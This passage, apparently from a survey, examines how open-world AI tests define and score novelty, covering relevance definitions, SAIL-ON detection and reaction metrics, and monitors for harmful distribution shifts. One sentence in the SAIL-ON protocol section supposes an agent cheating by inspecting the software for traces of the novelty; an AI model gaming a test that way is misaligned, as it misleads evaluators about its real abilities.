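Relevance is a much weaker condition because only one policy's score has to change, and that policy can be arbitrarily bad. In Dannenhauer and colleagues' framework, a policy can base its next action on anything the agent has observed. Suppose someone repaints the grid's white walls blue. One policy follows the usual route when the walls are white and stands still when they are blue. It scores 90 before the change and 0 after it, so the repainting is relevant.

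The same trick works for almost any change the agent can observe. If its observations reveal which environment it is in, some policy does well in one environment and deliberately loses points in the other. The only exception is a change the agent can recognize only when it is too late to affect its score. Requiring a change to be relevant therefore excludes very few of the changes an agent can notice.

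The definition doesn't exclude distant changes either. If someone digs a pit in a corner of the grid that no agent has any reason to visit, a policy that walks straight to that corner will score differently. This makes the pit relevant under the definition, even though it is the kind of change that Dannenhauer and colleagues want to filter out.

The pogo-stick task offers a less contrived case. In *OpenMIND*, Musliner, Pelican and colleagues describe an agent that plans its actions and adjusts its plans when something new turns up. They tested it with axes, which reduce the effort of breaking trees into logs. An agent that already has an axe should use it. But if the agent has only a recipe for one, making the axe takes more effort than it can save in a single game, so they advise ignoring the recipe.

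The recipe is still relevant by the formal definition, because it would change the score of a policy that makes an axe whenever possible. It would not change the best possible score or the score of an agent that keeps its old plan.

A weak relevance condition helps test designers because they don't know which agents will take the test, and a stricter condition might exclude changes that would have been useful for some of them. Counting repainted walls as relevant also matters less if the controllability condition excludes them afterwards. But this means that separating changes worth adapting to from the rest depends almost entirely on controllability.

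Another way to exclude foolish policies is to decide in advance which policies count. *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* (Kejriwal, Thomas and Li, 2026) does this with 30 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

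Every strategy played every other before and after each of 20 changes to the payoffs. The researchers scored each pairing so that the two players' shares added to 1, and defined a change's "global impact" as the average size of the shift in these shares. They ignored the direction of each shift because otherwise one player's gain would cancel the other's loss and the average would always be zero.

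Multiplying every payoff by 100 had no impact. If performance meant raw points, this change would be relevant by Dannenhauer and colleagues' definition, since a strategy that earned 90 points before would now earn 9,000. Some other changes had a large impact. For example, when the researchers made cooperating with a defector more profitable than exploiting a cooperator, strategies that often cooperated did much better than before.

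The weakness of this measure is that it depends on who is playing. Kejriwal and colleagues also tested ten poker strategies, most of them simple rules such as always matching the previous bet. Reshuffling the ranking of hands, so that a worthless hand might beat a full house, had little impact on these strategies, though a serious poker player would have to rethink the whole game. Because the strategies never adapt, a change like the short door has no impact unless one of them happens to use it.

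### An experiment with 136 changes

Dannenhauer and colleagues tested their generator on data-network, a problem from a competition for automated planners. A planner receives a formal description of what each available action requires and does, then works out a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The generator changes this description, for instance by giving an action an extra effect or removing one of its requirements. They estimate that single edits could produce more than 1.5 million versions of data-network. They narrowed the search to added effects that fit the existing actions and events, which left 136 changes.

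For each change, the researchers made ten problems whose starting conditions allowed the altered action or event to happen immediately. The planner produced two plans for each problem, one from the changed description and one from the original, and the researchers ran both in the changed environment. If the plans' costs differed on any of the ten problems, they called the change relevant.

All 136 changes were relevant by this test. Because the starting conditions favored that result, the researchers repeated the comparison on problems from the competition itself, and every change still made some difference. Compared with the original environment, where the average cost was 647, a few changes made the problems trivial, a good number made them easier, many had a small effect, and a few made them slightly harder.

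The experiment compares the costs of two plans in the same environment, whereas the formal definition compares one policy's performance across two environments. The experiment is therefore closer to measuring regret, using the plan made with knowledge of the change as a proxy for the best possible plan.

The mud in the grid is relevant by the definition, because it lowers the old policy's score by 20 points. In the experiment it would be irrelevant, because a planner that knew about the mud would choose the same route and get the same score as one that didn't. The repainted walls would also be irrelevant, since the paint gives a planner no reason to take a worse route. So the experiment avoids the problem of foolish policies, but because all 136 changes passed its test, it doesn't show that the test can filter anything out.

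It is also odd that some changes made the problems slightly harder. If the numbers come from comparing two plans in the same environment, a planner that finds the best plan should never do worse because it knows about a change. Either the planner sometimes missed the best plan, or the numbers come from comparing results before and after the change.

Planners sometimes produce worse plans when their model has more detail. Muhammad and colleagues put a fence around the crafting table in a simplified version of the pogo-stick world. An agent that expected the fence took 94.8 steps on average to finish, while one that did not took 90.4. The researchers think the extra detail in the first agent's model probably led the planner to worse plans. A test that counts any difference between two plans would classify the fence as relevant here, even if the planner caused the whole difference.

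Dannenhauer and colleagues left noticeability and controllability for future work. They point out that the planner can observe everything in data-network, so every change there is noticeable. They did not test controllability, but their comparison of plans bears on it. If the informed plan has a lower plan cost than the old plan, the agent has at least one better way to act. That would show the change is controllable if the old plan was optimal before the change, but they did not check whether it was.

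Bercasio, Wong and Dannenhauer say in *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation* (2023) that, a year later, filtering by relevance was still the only kind that had been demonstrated. In their own process, a person picks promising changes from the generator's output and tries them on a baseline agent. A change is "viable" if it significantly raises or lowers the agent's performance.

When every Monopoly player received $1,000 for passing Go, the baseline agent won about a fifth fewer games, presumably because its opponents made better use of the money. It won slightly more games when players lost $500 instead. But a change like the short door would fail this test, because a baseline agent that ignores the door scores the same as before. Bercasio and colleagues would then revise the change or give up on it.

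In all the novelties Singh and colleagues test, as with the swapped keys, the old strategy fails but the task can still be solved. On one set of tasks, the average success rate of seven language models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. Telling the models exactly what had changed recovered 71.7% of the loss on average, so detection alone would not have restored their full performance.

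## How open-world tests score changes that do not matter

SAIL-ON's evaluators score detection and task performance separately, so an agent that doesn't report a harmless change can get full marks for performance and zero for detection.

### The steps of a trial

Pinto and colleagues set out the protocol in 2022. The agent first trains on ordinary instances of the task, such as Angry Birds levels. In each trial, it then attempts a fixed sequence of instances, once each, starting with instances without the novelty and moving on to instances with it. After every instance, the evaluators record the agent's score and its estimate of the probability that a change has occurred. An estimate above the agent's own threshold counts as a report of novelty. The evaluators reset the agent after each trial, so nothing it learned during the trial carries over to the next.

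The evaluators run many trials with each novelty and vary when they introduce it. Pinto and colleagues assume that agents have been told to expect only one change per trial.

In Monopoly, an instance is a whole game, and the score is the share of games the agent wins against three opponents that don't adapt. Kejriwal and Thomas give the example of a 40-game trial in which the novelty arrives in the tenth. The agent sends a yes-or-no signal once it is confident that something has changed, rather than estimating a probability. The evaluators also rely on good faith, because an agent could cheat by looking for traces of the novelty in the software rather than in the game.

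### Scoring detection

A trial counts as correctly detected if the agent reports novelty at least once after the change and never before it. The main detection score is the percentage of correctly detected trials, or CDT. Evaluators also record the percentage of trials with a false positive, which is a report made before the change.

The last detection score is the delay, the average number of changed instances that pass before the agent reports novelty. It covers only correctly detected trials, so an agent that detects a change in one trial out of fifty, but does so immediately, has a perfect delay. *NovPhy* also counts the instance in which the agent makes its report, so the best possible delay is 1 there and 0 elsewhere.

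Pinto and colleagues prefer these scores to accuracy, which depends on how many ordinary and changed levels a trial has. In a trial with 10 ordinary levels and 100 changed ones, an agent that reports novelty at every level has an accuracy of about 91% without having detected anything, but its CDT is zero.

None of these scores depends on how the change affects the task. A report always counts as wrong if it comes before the change, and always counts as right if it comes after the change and there was no earlier false alarm.

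### Scoring the reaction

The reaction scores compare the agent with the baseline agent. In the formulas below, A is the agent's average score and B is the baseline agent's.

Novelty reaction performance (NRP) compares the agent's score after the change with the baseline agent's score before it. Holder and colleagues define it in 2025 as a simple ratio:

NRP = A_after / B_before.

Pinto and colleagues' formula from 2022 is different:

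NRP = A_after / (A_after + B_before).

If the agent does as well after the change as the baseline agent did before it, NRP is 1 by the 2025 formula and 0.5 by the 2022 formula. If it does half as well, NRP is 0.5 and 0.33 respectively. An NRP of 0.5 can therefore mean that the agent matches the baseline or that it does half as well, so readers need to know which formula a paper uses. The ratio was in use before 2022. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) uses it to describe the evaluation of a Monopoly agent.

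Performance task improvement (PTI) compares the two agents after the change:

PTI = A_after / (A_after + B_after).

A PTI of 0.5 means that they do equally well. Evaluators calculate PTI over all the changed instances, and separately over the first 10% and the last 10%. Pinto and colleagues had already used the end-of-trial version in 2022, under the name asymptotic novelty reaction performance (ANRP). Their other score, double-ended novelty reaction performance (DNRP), compares the agent's results at the end of the trial with its results just after the change, and is above 0.5 if the agent improved.

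The muddy grid from the previous section shows how NRP and PTI differ. Suppose the agent and the baseline agent both score 90 points before the mud and 70 after it. By the 2025 formula, NRP is 70/90, or 0.78, which reflects the drop in performance. PTI is 70/140, or 0.5, because the mud slows both agents equally. Neither score measures regret, because they don't compare the agent with the best possible score.

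### Two agents and a change of color

In the earlier Monopoly example, an evaluator turns both blue properties lime green, which doesn't affect anyone's score. Suppose two agents and the baseline agent each win 60% of their games, both before and after the change. In every trial, one of the two agents reports the change in the third game after it happens, while the other never reports anything.

| Score | Agent that reports the change | Agent that stays silent |
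|---|---|---|
| CDT | 100% | 0% |
| Trials with a false positive | 0% | 0% |
| Delay | 2 games | Undefined |
| NRP (2025 formula) | 1 | 1 |
| NRP (2022 formula) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| PTI | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agents play equally well, but one has the best possible CDT and the other has the worst. Their CDTs would be the same even if the change had bankrupted them both. To get a good CDT, an agent has to report every change, whatever its effect. That requirement fits DARPA's broad definition of novelty but not Langley's narrower one.

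The reaction scores can show whether an agent overreacts to an irrelevant change. If the reporting agent starts experimenting with the green properties and its win rate falls to 50%, its NRP falls to 0.83 by the 2025 formula and its PTI falls to 0.45. If it reports the change and keeps playing as before, neither score falls.

The scoring scheme for SAIL-ON's military scenario has the opposite weakness. According to *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023), an agent scores 1 if it destroys the target without friendly casualties, 0.5 if it leaves the target standing but loses nobody, and 0 if it fails. The researchers treat a score of 1 as a sign that the agent successfully detected and characterized the novelty. But if the change made no difference to the mission, an agent could win without noticing it and still get credit for detecting and characterizing it. The researchers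 also planned to use CDT, delay and the reaction scores, which would help to distinguish agents that noticed the change from those that didn't.

### Detection and performance in practice

Pinto and colleagues tested their scores on two Angry Birds agents, A and B, designed to handle novelty. They ran 50 trials for each of 18 novelties. Each trial had 10 to 20 ordinary levels, followed by 100 changed ones. The baseline was the average score of three agents from an Angry Birds competition.

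The paper gives results for selected cases, four of which include both detection and reaction scores for the same agent and novelty. NRP here follows the 2022 formula, and the categories are those from the previous section.

| Novelty | Agent | CDT | Delay (levels) | NRP | ANRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (no. 1) | B | 60% | 44.3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bonus (no. 14) | B | 100% | 4.3 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
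| Hazard (no. 15) | A | 84% | 8.8 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hazard (no. 15) | B | 100% | 8.3 | 0.12 | 0.74 |

On the neutral novelty, agent B scored about as well as the baseline agents had before the change, and the baseline agents were still doing about as well as B by the end of the trial. So the change seems to have been irrelevant to both, at least as measured by the drop in performance. Agent B reported it in 60% of trials, but its reaction scores all stayed at 0.50. Agent A did not correctly detect it in any trial. Pinto and colleagues correctly conclude that B outperformed A on this novelty by CDT, but there is no sign in B's scores that detecting the change helped it.

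Agent A reported the hazard in 84% of trials, after about nine levels on average. In the other 16%, it had already raised a false alarm, so it never simply missed the change. It still scored nothing afterwards. Agent B detected the hazard about as quickly and finished with roughly three times the baseline score.

It is less clear whether B adapted. Pinto and colleagues say it did, because it outperformed the baseline agents. But its DNRP was 0.50, so it did not improve during the trial. They say a DNRP of about 0.5 means an agent either adjusted immediately or did not adjust at all. B's usual tactics may have suited the changed levels better than the baseline agents' tactics did.

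In Monopoly, too, detecting a change more often did not mean winning more games. In an independent evaluation with 100 games per trial, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' agent won 76.5% of its ordinary games. On novelties that changed the positions or color groups of properties and that the evaluators rated hard, it correctly detected the change in only 32% of trials but won 81.6% of its games. On hard novelties that introduced new kinds of objects or actions, it detected the change in 48% of trials but won only 28.9% of its games. No rival team detected this second group of hard novelties in more than 24% of trials, yet one rival won 43.2% of its games.

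The agent might have won even more games if it had detected more of the changes, so these figures don't prove that detection is useless. The 32% could mean that the agent is poor at detection, or that many of the rearrangements barely affected play and so left few signs. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, who designed the agent, could not check which explanation was right because the evaluators kept the novelties secret from them. They say the agent is robust because it values each possible move using the game's current rents, prices and color groups, with few fixed numbers.

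### The lessons SAIL-ON's leaders drew

These results fit the lessons that Holder and colleagues, who include SAIL-ON's program manager, drew from the program's three major evaluations. They found that how well agents reacted to novelty did not directly depend on how accurately they detected it, and that some agents were robust without adapting. They also report that characterizing novelty did not significantly improve adaptation, although by the final phase every agent had to characterize the novelties it met. Their article presents these as general lessons without supporting figures, so it is hard to judge how strong the effects were.

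The finding about characterization may partly reflect the task, which was to classify novelties into the program's eight types, in a language agreed with the evaluators. A chess program could correctly classify a novelty as a change in "relations" without identifying that the rooks and bishops had swapped places. More specific information can help a lot, as it did for Singh and colleagues' language models.

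Evaluators could measure the value of detection more directly by comparing an agent's scores with and without a signal that marks when the change happens. SAIL-ON's software allows for this. *Continuous Open-set Novelty Detection, Discovery, Adaptation (CONDDA)*, a DARPA SAIL-ON documentation page for tests with images and videos, describes one version with a "red light" that marks the start of the novelty and one without. DARPA did not use that protocol in its evaluations. *NovPhy* also has informed and uninformed versions, but it tested all seven learning agents in the informed version and all three agents that follow hand-written rules in the uninformed one. Any difference between the two groups could therefore come from the agents' design rather than from the information.

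### Which changes get into the tests

How to interpret an agent's detection score also depends on which changes the evaluators chose. *NovPhy* deliberately excludes irrelevant ones. In each of its 40 combinations of a novelty and a physical scenario, the agent must deal with the novelty to solve the task. It also pairs ordinary tasks with changed ones that always require a different solution. If gravity reverses, for example, the agent may have to roll an object up a ramp instead of down.

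Making the old solution fail is a good way to test adaptation, because an agent can't succeed by repeating it. But the researchers acknowledge that this makes detection trivial, since an agent only has to check whether its old solution still works. They suggest that detection could be tested separately, in trials where the same solution works before and after the change. They left these trials out because they were mainly interested in adaptation.

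*NovelCraft* contains 53 novelties from the pogo-stick world, and 51 of them are objects, such as jukeboxes and cakes, that neither help nor hinder the agent. Only two affect the task: a fence that blocks access to trees and a new kind of tree that the agent can harvest more efficiently.

In the dataset's visual test, a program has to flag any image containing something outside five "normal" classes, which the researchers chose because they appeared in plenty of images. Flagging a jukebox counts as a correct detection, even though the jukebox doesn't get in the agent's way. The fence does get in the way, but flagging it counts as an error because it is one of the normal classes.

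The researchers measured false alarms, but they counted only normal images that a program flagged, so flagging an irrelevant object never counted as a false alarm. The programs struggled to catch novel images without also flagging many normal ones. When they were set to catch 95% of the novel images, even the best one also flagged 78% of the normal images. When 80% of the flagged images had to be novel, no program caught more than 3% of the novel ones.

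Another test in *NovelCraft* combines images with a written record of everything in the game world. It leaves out the 51 irrelevant objects because a program could detect them just by finding an unfamiliar name in the record. It keeps the fence and the tree, and adds a character who helps the agent and another who steals from it. These novelties all affect the task, but *NovelCraft* selected them because they were harder to detect.

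Goel and colleagues' testbed, *NovelGym*, has 12 novelties. Three are nuisance novelties by their definition: traders who are sometimes busy, traders who wander around, and a world divided into two rooms. They used none of these three to evaluate agents, only four detrimental novelties and one beneficial one, a chest.

Including the nuisance novelties would not have revealed much about detection, because all five of the testbed's scores measure task success or time taken. *NovGrid*'s scores also measure only performance. Even the time an agent takes to adapt is hard to interpret when its performance has not dropped. The chest barely affected the success rate of the agents that learn by trial and error, so there was no recovery period to measure. Goel and colleagues instead trained them for a fixed period, and their results list the same adaptation time, 24,000 time steps, for both.

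An evaluator who includes irrelevant changes also has to consider whether an agent could detect them. *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (Pinto, Xue and colleagues, 2021) studies objects in Angry Birds that look the same as before but have different physical properties. For each level, its method works out which objects a bird can hit, what else would move as a result, and whether the altered object would move in a way that reveals the change. Altered friction, for example, might show when a block slides but not when it falls. If the agent can't reach or move the block, it can't detect the change. If no shot in a level could make the block behave differently, the change can't affect the score either, so failing to report it doesn't mean the agent missed something it could have seen or used.

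### What relevant changes cannot show about false alarms

Suppose one agent reports every change, and another reports only changes that stop its old plan from working. Every change in *NovPhy* stops the old plan from working, so both agents could have a CDT of 100%, and the evaluator could not tell that they behave differently.

Suppose both agents are put to use and meet 100 changes in a year, five of which affect their task. The first agent raises 100 alarms, 95 of them about changes that don't affect its score, while the second raises five. If each alarm makes the agent stop and relearn its task, the first agent will waste a lot of time. The test would not measure this wasted time, because relearning is always useful there. Filtering out irrelevant changes when generating novelties, as Dannenhauer and colleagues propose, would also leave it unmeasured.

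In a SAIL-ON trial, a false positive is a report of novelty when nothing has changed, usually because the agent has mistaken ordinary variation for novelty. The false-positive rate therefore doesn't measure how an agent responds to changes that are real but irrelevant. An agent might have no false positives and still report novelty whenever someone repaints a wall.

The trials are not a very demanding test of ordinary false positives either, because every trial contains a change. In Pinto and colleagues' study, an agent that ignored the game and reported novelty at the 21st level of each trial would have had a CDT of 100%, no false positives and a delay of no more than 10 levels. If the starting points were evenly spread, its average delay would have been about five levels, shorter than agent B's on five of the six novelties for which the paper gives B's delay. The agent would have needed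 to know when changes tend to start, which the evaluators hid. Still, a few trials with no change would catch an agent that relied on such a schedule.

*NovelCraft*'s combined test includes unchanged episodes. With the alarm threshold set so that 95% of alarms were correct, the best program caught about 75% of the changed episodes but also flagged 22% of the unchanged ones. Only 5% of its alarms were false because most of the test episodes contained a change. If changes were rare, a much larger share of its alarms would be false.

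To measure how agents treat irrelevant changes, evaluators would need trials in which something changes but the agent's old behavior still works as well as any other. They would also need to report CDT for those trials separately, because in a combined score, reporting a repainted wall helps an agent as much as reporting a door that no longer opens.

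## The case for responding only to changes that matter

Someone who runs an agent for a year may not want to hear about every repainted wall. The case for letting the agent ignore such changes has three premises: most changes do no harm, every alarm takes some time or effort to handle, and an agent can recognize harm to its task without recognizing every change.

Much of the evidence concerns prediction models, such as image classifiers, rather than agents that act. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a change in the data such a model receives. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue that a monitor should warn about harmful shifts and ignore benign ones.

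### Most changes are harmless

A world usually contains much more than any one task involves. In *Task Scoping*, Kumar, Fishman and colleagues (2020) built a simplified Minecraft world with about 10^135 possible states. An agent planning how to dye wool blue needs to distinguish only about 10^25, because most of what could change in that world doesn't affect that task.

Even changes designed to harm a model's performance often don't. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) trained models on data with most examples of a certain kind removed, then gradually brought those examples back. They generated 7,273 such shifts across four datasets. When they checked the models' true errors, 17% of the shifts had raised the average error, while 41% had raised the share of unusually large errors. The number of harmless changes therefore depends heavily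 on how a researcher measures harm.

The share of changes that are harmless also depends on what is changed. Dannenhauer and colleagues changed the effects of actions and events, and every change made some difference, whereas nearly all of *NovelCraft*'s novelties were objects that the agent could walk past. Researchers chose all of these changes, so the figures don't estimate how many changes would be harmless in everyday use.

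### Each alarm costs something

An alarm about a deployed model may bring in a human expert or lead to retraining. Podkopaev and Ramdas warn that unnecessary alarms can cause delays and make a model much more expensive to run. For agents, SAIL-ON's leaders found that detecting novelty and adapting to it compete for the same resources.

False alarms also accumulate when a monitor runs continuously. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a standard statistical bound with a 10% error rate. The bound stayed within that rate when they checked it once, but when they rechecked it as new data came in, the chance of at least one error soon rose well above 10%.

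How much time and computation an alarm requires depends on how the agent responds. Retraining a model takes a lot of both, while adding a line to a log takes almost none. Saving time and computation is therefore a good reason not to relearn a task after every change, but a weaker reason not to notice the change.

### Ignoring by proof

The third premise needs the most support. An agent can safely ignore part of the world if someone has proved that it makes no difference to the task.

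*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) gives five conditions, from strictest to loosest, under which an agent may treat two states of the world as one. The "value" of an action here is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it.

| Condition | The agent may merge two states if |
|---|---|
| Model-irrelevance | Every action brings the same reward and the same chances of reaching each group of merged states |
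| Qπ-irrelevance | Every action has the same value, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards |
| Q\*-irrelevance | Every action has the same value if the agent acts optimally afterwards |
| a\*-irrelevance | The same action is best in both states and has the same value in both |
| Policy-irrelevance | The same action is best in both states |

Suppose a robot stands at a door under a lamp that is either white or blue. It can open the door or wait, and then the task ends. These are the rewards in three versions of the task:

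| Version | Open, white lamp | Open, blue lamp | Wait, white lamp | Wait, blue lamp | Strictest condition met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | Model-irrelevance |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 | a\*-irrelevance |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 | Policy-irrelevance |

If the lamp turns from white to blue in version 3, the robot scores four points less, but opening the door is still its best choice, so the drop is 4 and the regret is 0. Policy-irrelevance therefore corresponds to the zero-regret test, while a\*-irrelevance also requires the best score to stay the same. Li and colleagues show that under policy-irrelevance, the loosest of the five conditions, the best policy for the merged problem may not be the best for the original one. The other four conditions guarantee that it is.

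Kumar and colleagues automate this kind of reasoning for planning problems. Their method, task scoping, starts with the variables named in the goal and finds the actions that affect them. It then adds every variable those actions require, unless the requirement is already met at the start and none of the actions it has kept could undo it. It repeats this until nothing is left to add, and the planner can ignore all other variables.

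The running example is a playroom where an agent frightens a toy monkey by throwing a ball at a bell. This works only while music is playing, and the agent can turn the music on only if the lights are on. The thermostat affects nothing else, so it is irrelevant whatever the starting conditions. The lights are irrelevant only when the music is already playing at the start.

Kumar and colleagues prove that every plan for the reduced problem also works in the full one, and that the reduction never removes the best plan. In their Minecraft world, it cut the time to find a plan for dyeing wool from 168 seconds to about 5, including the time spent scoping. For making a bed, the time fell from 3,450 seconds to 212. On one delivery problem, however, scoping and planning together took longer than planning alone.

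These proofs hold only for the model, starting point and goal that the agent was given. If the music stops by itself, which the model doesn't allow for, the lights matter again. If heat starts to deflate the ball, the thermostat matters, even though the proof covered every starting point. Many novelties also change the rules from which the proof was derived.

An agent that has stopped registering a variable will have trouble adapting if that variable starts to matter. Suppose the robot in version 1 no longer registers the lamp's color, and someone rewires the door so that the robot loses 10 points for opening it under a blue lamp. The robot now sometimes gains 10 points and sometimes loses 10 in what looks like the same state. It can tell that something is wrong, but it can't connect the losses with the lamp. If the lamp is blue half the time, opening the door earns nothing on average. A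 robot that could see the color would open the door only under the white lamp and average 5 points.

The agent can avoid this by leaving variables out of its plans while still observing them. In Kumar and colleagues' method, the agent keeps a full model of the world and reduces it separately for each task, so it could repeat the scoping after a change. But it would first have to notice that its full model had become wrong.

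### Testing for harm

An agent can also leave the world unmonitored and monitor its own results. Podkopaev and Ramdas do this with a model's risk, meaning its expected loss, such as the share of cases it gets wrong. A user chooses a tolerance, ε, for how much the risk may rise. The test then has three steps:

1. Using labeled examples from before deployment, calculate an upper bound, U, on the model's original risk.
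2. As labeled examples arrive after deployment, keep updating a lower bound, L, on its current risk.
3. Raise an alarm when L > U + ε.

In one simulation, 1,000 examples from before deployment gave a margin of about 2.5 percentage points, so a model that made errors in 10% of them would have an upper bound of 12.5% on its error rate. If the tolerance is 5 points, the alarm sounds once the lower bound on the error rate after deployment exceeds 17.5%. This lower bound is designed to hold at all times at once, so the user can check it after every example. If the risk never rises by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever getting an alarm stays below a limit the user sets in advance.

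Podkopaev and Ramdas tried this on a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. They blurred some digits, drew zigzags over others, and shifted others within the image. Only the shifted digits consistently set off the alarm, although they look the least damaged to a person. In a second experiment, with photographs, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog was consistently harmful. The model in that experiment gave a set of possible labels for each image, and fog did less harm when the sets were larger, so the same fog can be harmful or benign depending on how the model makes its predictions.

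When conditions may keep changing, the test uses the average risk since deployment, which can make it slow. Suppose a model has handled 10,000 cases with a 10% error rate, and the rate then jumps to 30%. The average won't pass 15% for about another 3,300 cases, and the statistical margins delay the alarm further. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time step so that earlier successes don't mask a recent rise in errors. The guarantee is then weaker, because it limits how often false alarms occur on average, not the chance of ever having one.

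The test measures a drop in performance rather than regret, so it can raise an alarm when the model has nothing to learn. *What Changed?* (2026) compares detectors that monitor a model's errors. Some raised false alarms on unchanged data at every setting. Those that could avoid this still raised alarms when the mix of inputs changed but the rule linking inputs to correct answers did not. Such an alarm is a signal to retrain the model, which was the wrong response. The mud on every route in the grid example is a similar case.

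### Errors or unfamiliar inputs?

A model can get familiar inputs wrong and unfamiliar ones right. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) apply this point to runtime monitors, which reject a model's unsafe predictions before they can do damage. Many researchers judge monitors by how well they spot out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. Guérin and colleagues think researchers should instead judge them by how well they spot wrong predictions. They call inputs the model gets wrong "out of model scope".

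One classifier labels 94% of ordinary test images correctly, and 80% after a moderate change in brightness. If the altered images count as out-of-distribution, a perfect detector will reject them all, including the 80% that the classifier labels correctly. It will also accept the 6% of ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong.

Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of this kind with 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two networks. Some sets showed only things the networks had no label for, so every prediction about them was wrong. Even with these sets, the detector missed more than 7% of a network's errors in most cases, because the networks also misclassified some familiar images. It did worse with distorted images and images altered to fool the network.

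This is a good argument about how to score monitors, but it helps less with building them. Researchers can count wrong predictions using a labeled test set, but a monitor in use has no labels and has to estimate which predictions are wrong. Guérin and colleagues do suggest fitting the monitor without the training images that the model misclassifies. For one type of monitor, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%.

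*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses "out of model scope" differently, to describe an input for which the model's internal representation lacks the features its predictions rely on. A monitor can check this without knowing the right answer, and it may catch a confident but unfounded prediction about a normal-looking image.

### When the right answers come late

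Monitoring errors requires labels (the correct answers), which may be unavailable for a long time. In fraud detection and credit scoring, they arrive weeks or months after the decision, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026).

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows how much late labels can delay the detection of a model's decline. In its simulation, the share of the model's positive predictions that were correct fell from 78% to below 70%, and no monitor that worked without labels gave a reliable signal. An alarm came soon after the decline began when labels were immediate, and several steps later (at about 1.7 days per step) when they were a week late. Mental-health outcomes can take months or years to become known, and with delays that long the simulation ended before any alarm.

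The obvious alternative, comparing new inputs with old ones, requires no labels but can flag harmless changes. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) explains that this happens because such comparisons take no account of how well the model is doing. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, describes the same trade-off.

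Amoukou and colleagues try to detect only harmful shifts, without labels for the new data. They train a second model to estimate the first model's error on each input. Its estimates are poor, but they only have to separate large errors from small ones. The researchers use old labeled data to choose a cutoff, then raise an alarm if the share of inputs with estimates above it grows too much.

On their artificial shifts, this method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. They also tested models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, training each on census data from one US state and applying it to other states and years. There the method detected fewer than half of the harmful shifts (48%), with 2% false alarms. Putting the estimated errors straight into Podkopaev and Ramdas's test detected 1%.

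The method's protection against false alarms also depends on the assumption that easy inputs that look difficult do not become more common after the change. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in realistic data, but an unfamiliar change might cause larger ones.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents another monitor, D3M, which treats disagreement between predictions as a sign that the model may be failing. Its guarantees also hold only under certain assumptions, and the share of harmful shifts it caught varied between runs.

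No method that uses only inputs can catch every harmful change. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* concludes that when the correct answers change but the inputs look the same, the change is undetectable without labels. When the keys are swapped, for example, the door and both keys look as they did before, so the agent can't discover the swap until it tries the yellow key.

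A few labels help a great deal. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, have another model guess the missing labels, then use a small number of true labels to correct for its mistakes. In the simplest version,

estimated risk = guessed risk on unlabeled data + (true risk − guessed risk) on labeled data.

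Suppose the guessed labels imply an 8% error rate on the unlabeled data. On the labeled data they imply 9%, but the true rate there is 15%. The estimate is then 8 + (15 − 9), or 14%. This corrects the bias however bad the guesses are, so the limit on false alarms doesn't depend on the quality of the guesses. Zhang and colleagues report faster and more accurate monitoring than with existing methods, including when one language model judged another's answers. But their method needs some true labels at every step, so it doesn't solve the problem of labels that arrive a year late.

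### How much harm to tolerate

The user also has to choose the tolerance. The monitor may raise alarms about trivial losses if the tolerance is low, and it ignores moderate losses, however long they last, if the tolerance is high. Podkopaev and Ramdas used 5 or 10 percentage points in their experiments, but their mathematics doesn't determine how large a loss is acceptable. A five-point rise in errors may not matter in an app that sorts holiday photos, but it could be serious in medical diagnosis.

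The tolerance also affects detection speed. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay of its test is inversely related to how much the change increases the loss. The test therefore detects severe harm quickly but can take a long time to gather enough evidence of slight harm.

A monitor that tolerates small rises in average risk can also miss harm to a small group. Suppose a model makes errors in 10% of cases, and a change raises this to 90% for one case in twenty. The overall error rate rises only to 14%, so a monitor with a tolerance of 5 points is not meant to raise an alarm. Measuring the share of large errors, as Amoukou and colleagues do, can make such harm more visible when errors vary in size.

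### Waiting for a plan to fail

Agents that plan have another source of evidence, because their plans specify what each action should achieve. *RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) considers only novelties that bring the agent's plan to an impasse, so every novelty it covers is relevant to the plan by definition.

After each action, the agent checks whether the expected effects have occurred. If they haven't, it looks for a solution it has already learned, and if it has none, it tries to learn one by trial and error. In one version of the pogo-stick task, the agent can get rubber only by placing its tap beside a new kind of tree. Its usual way of extracting rubber fails, so it experiments, favoring unfamiliar objects and actions. Once it has the rubber, it stores the solution and returns to its original plan. It relearns only one step of the task and ignores changes that don't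 get in its way.

But a change can do harm without making any action fail. Suppose mud covers only the agent's usual ten-square route in the grid, so that the route takes 30 time steps, while a dry detour takes 12. The agent still reaches every square it expects to, so it never meets an impasse, but it scores 70 points when it could score 88.

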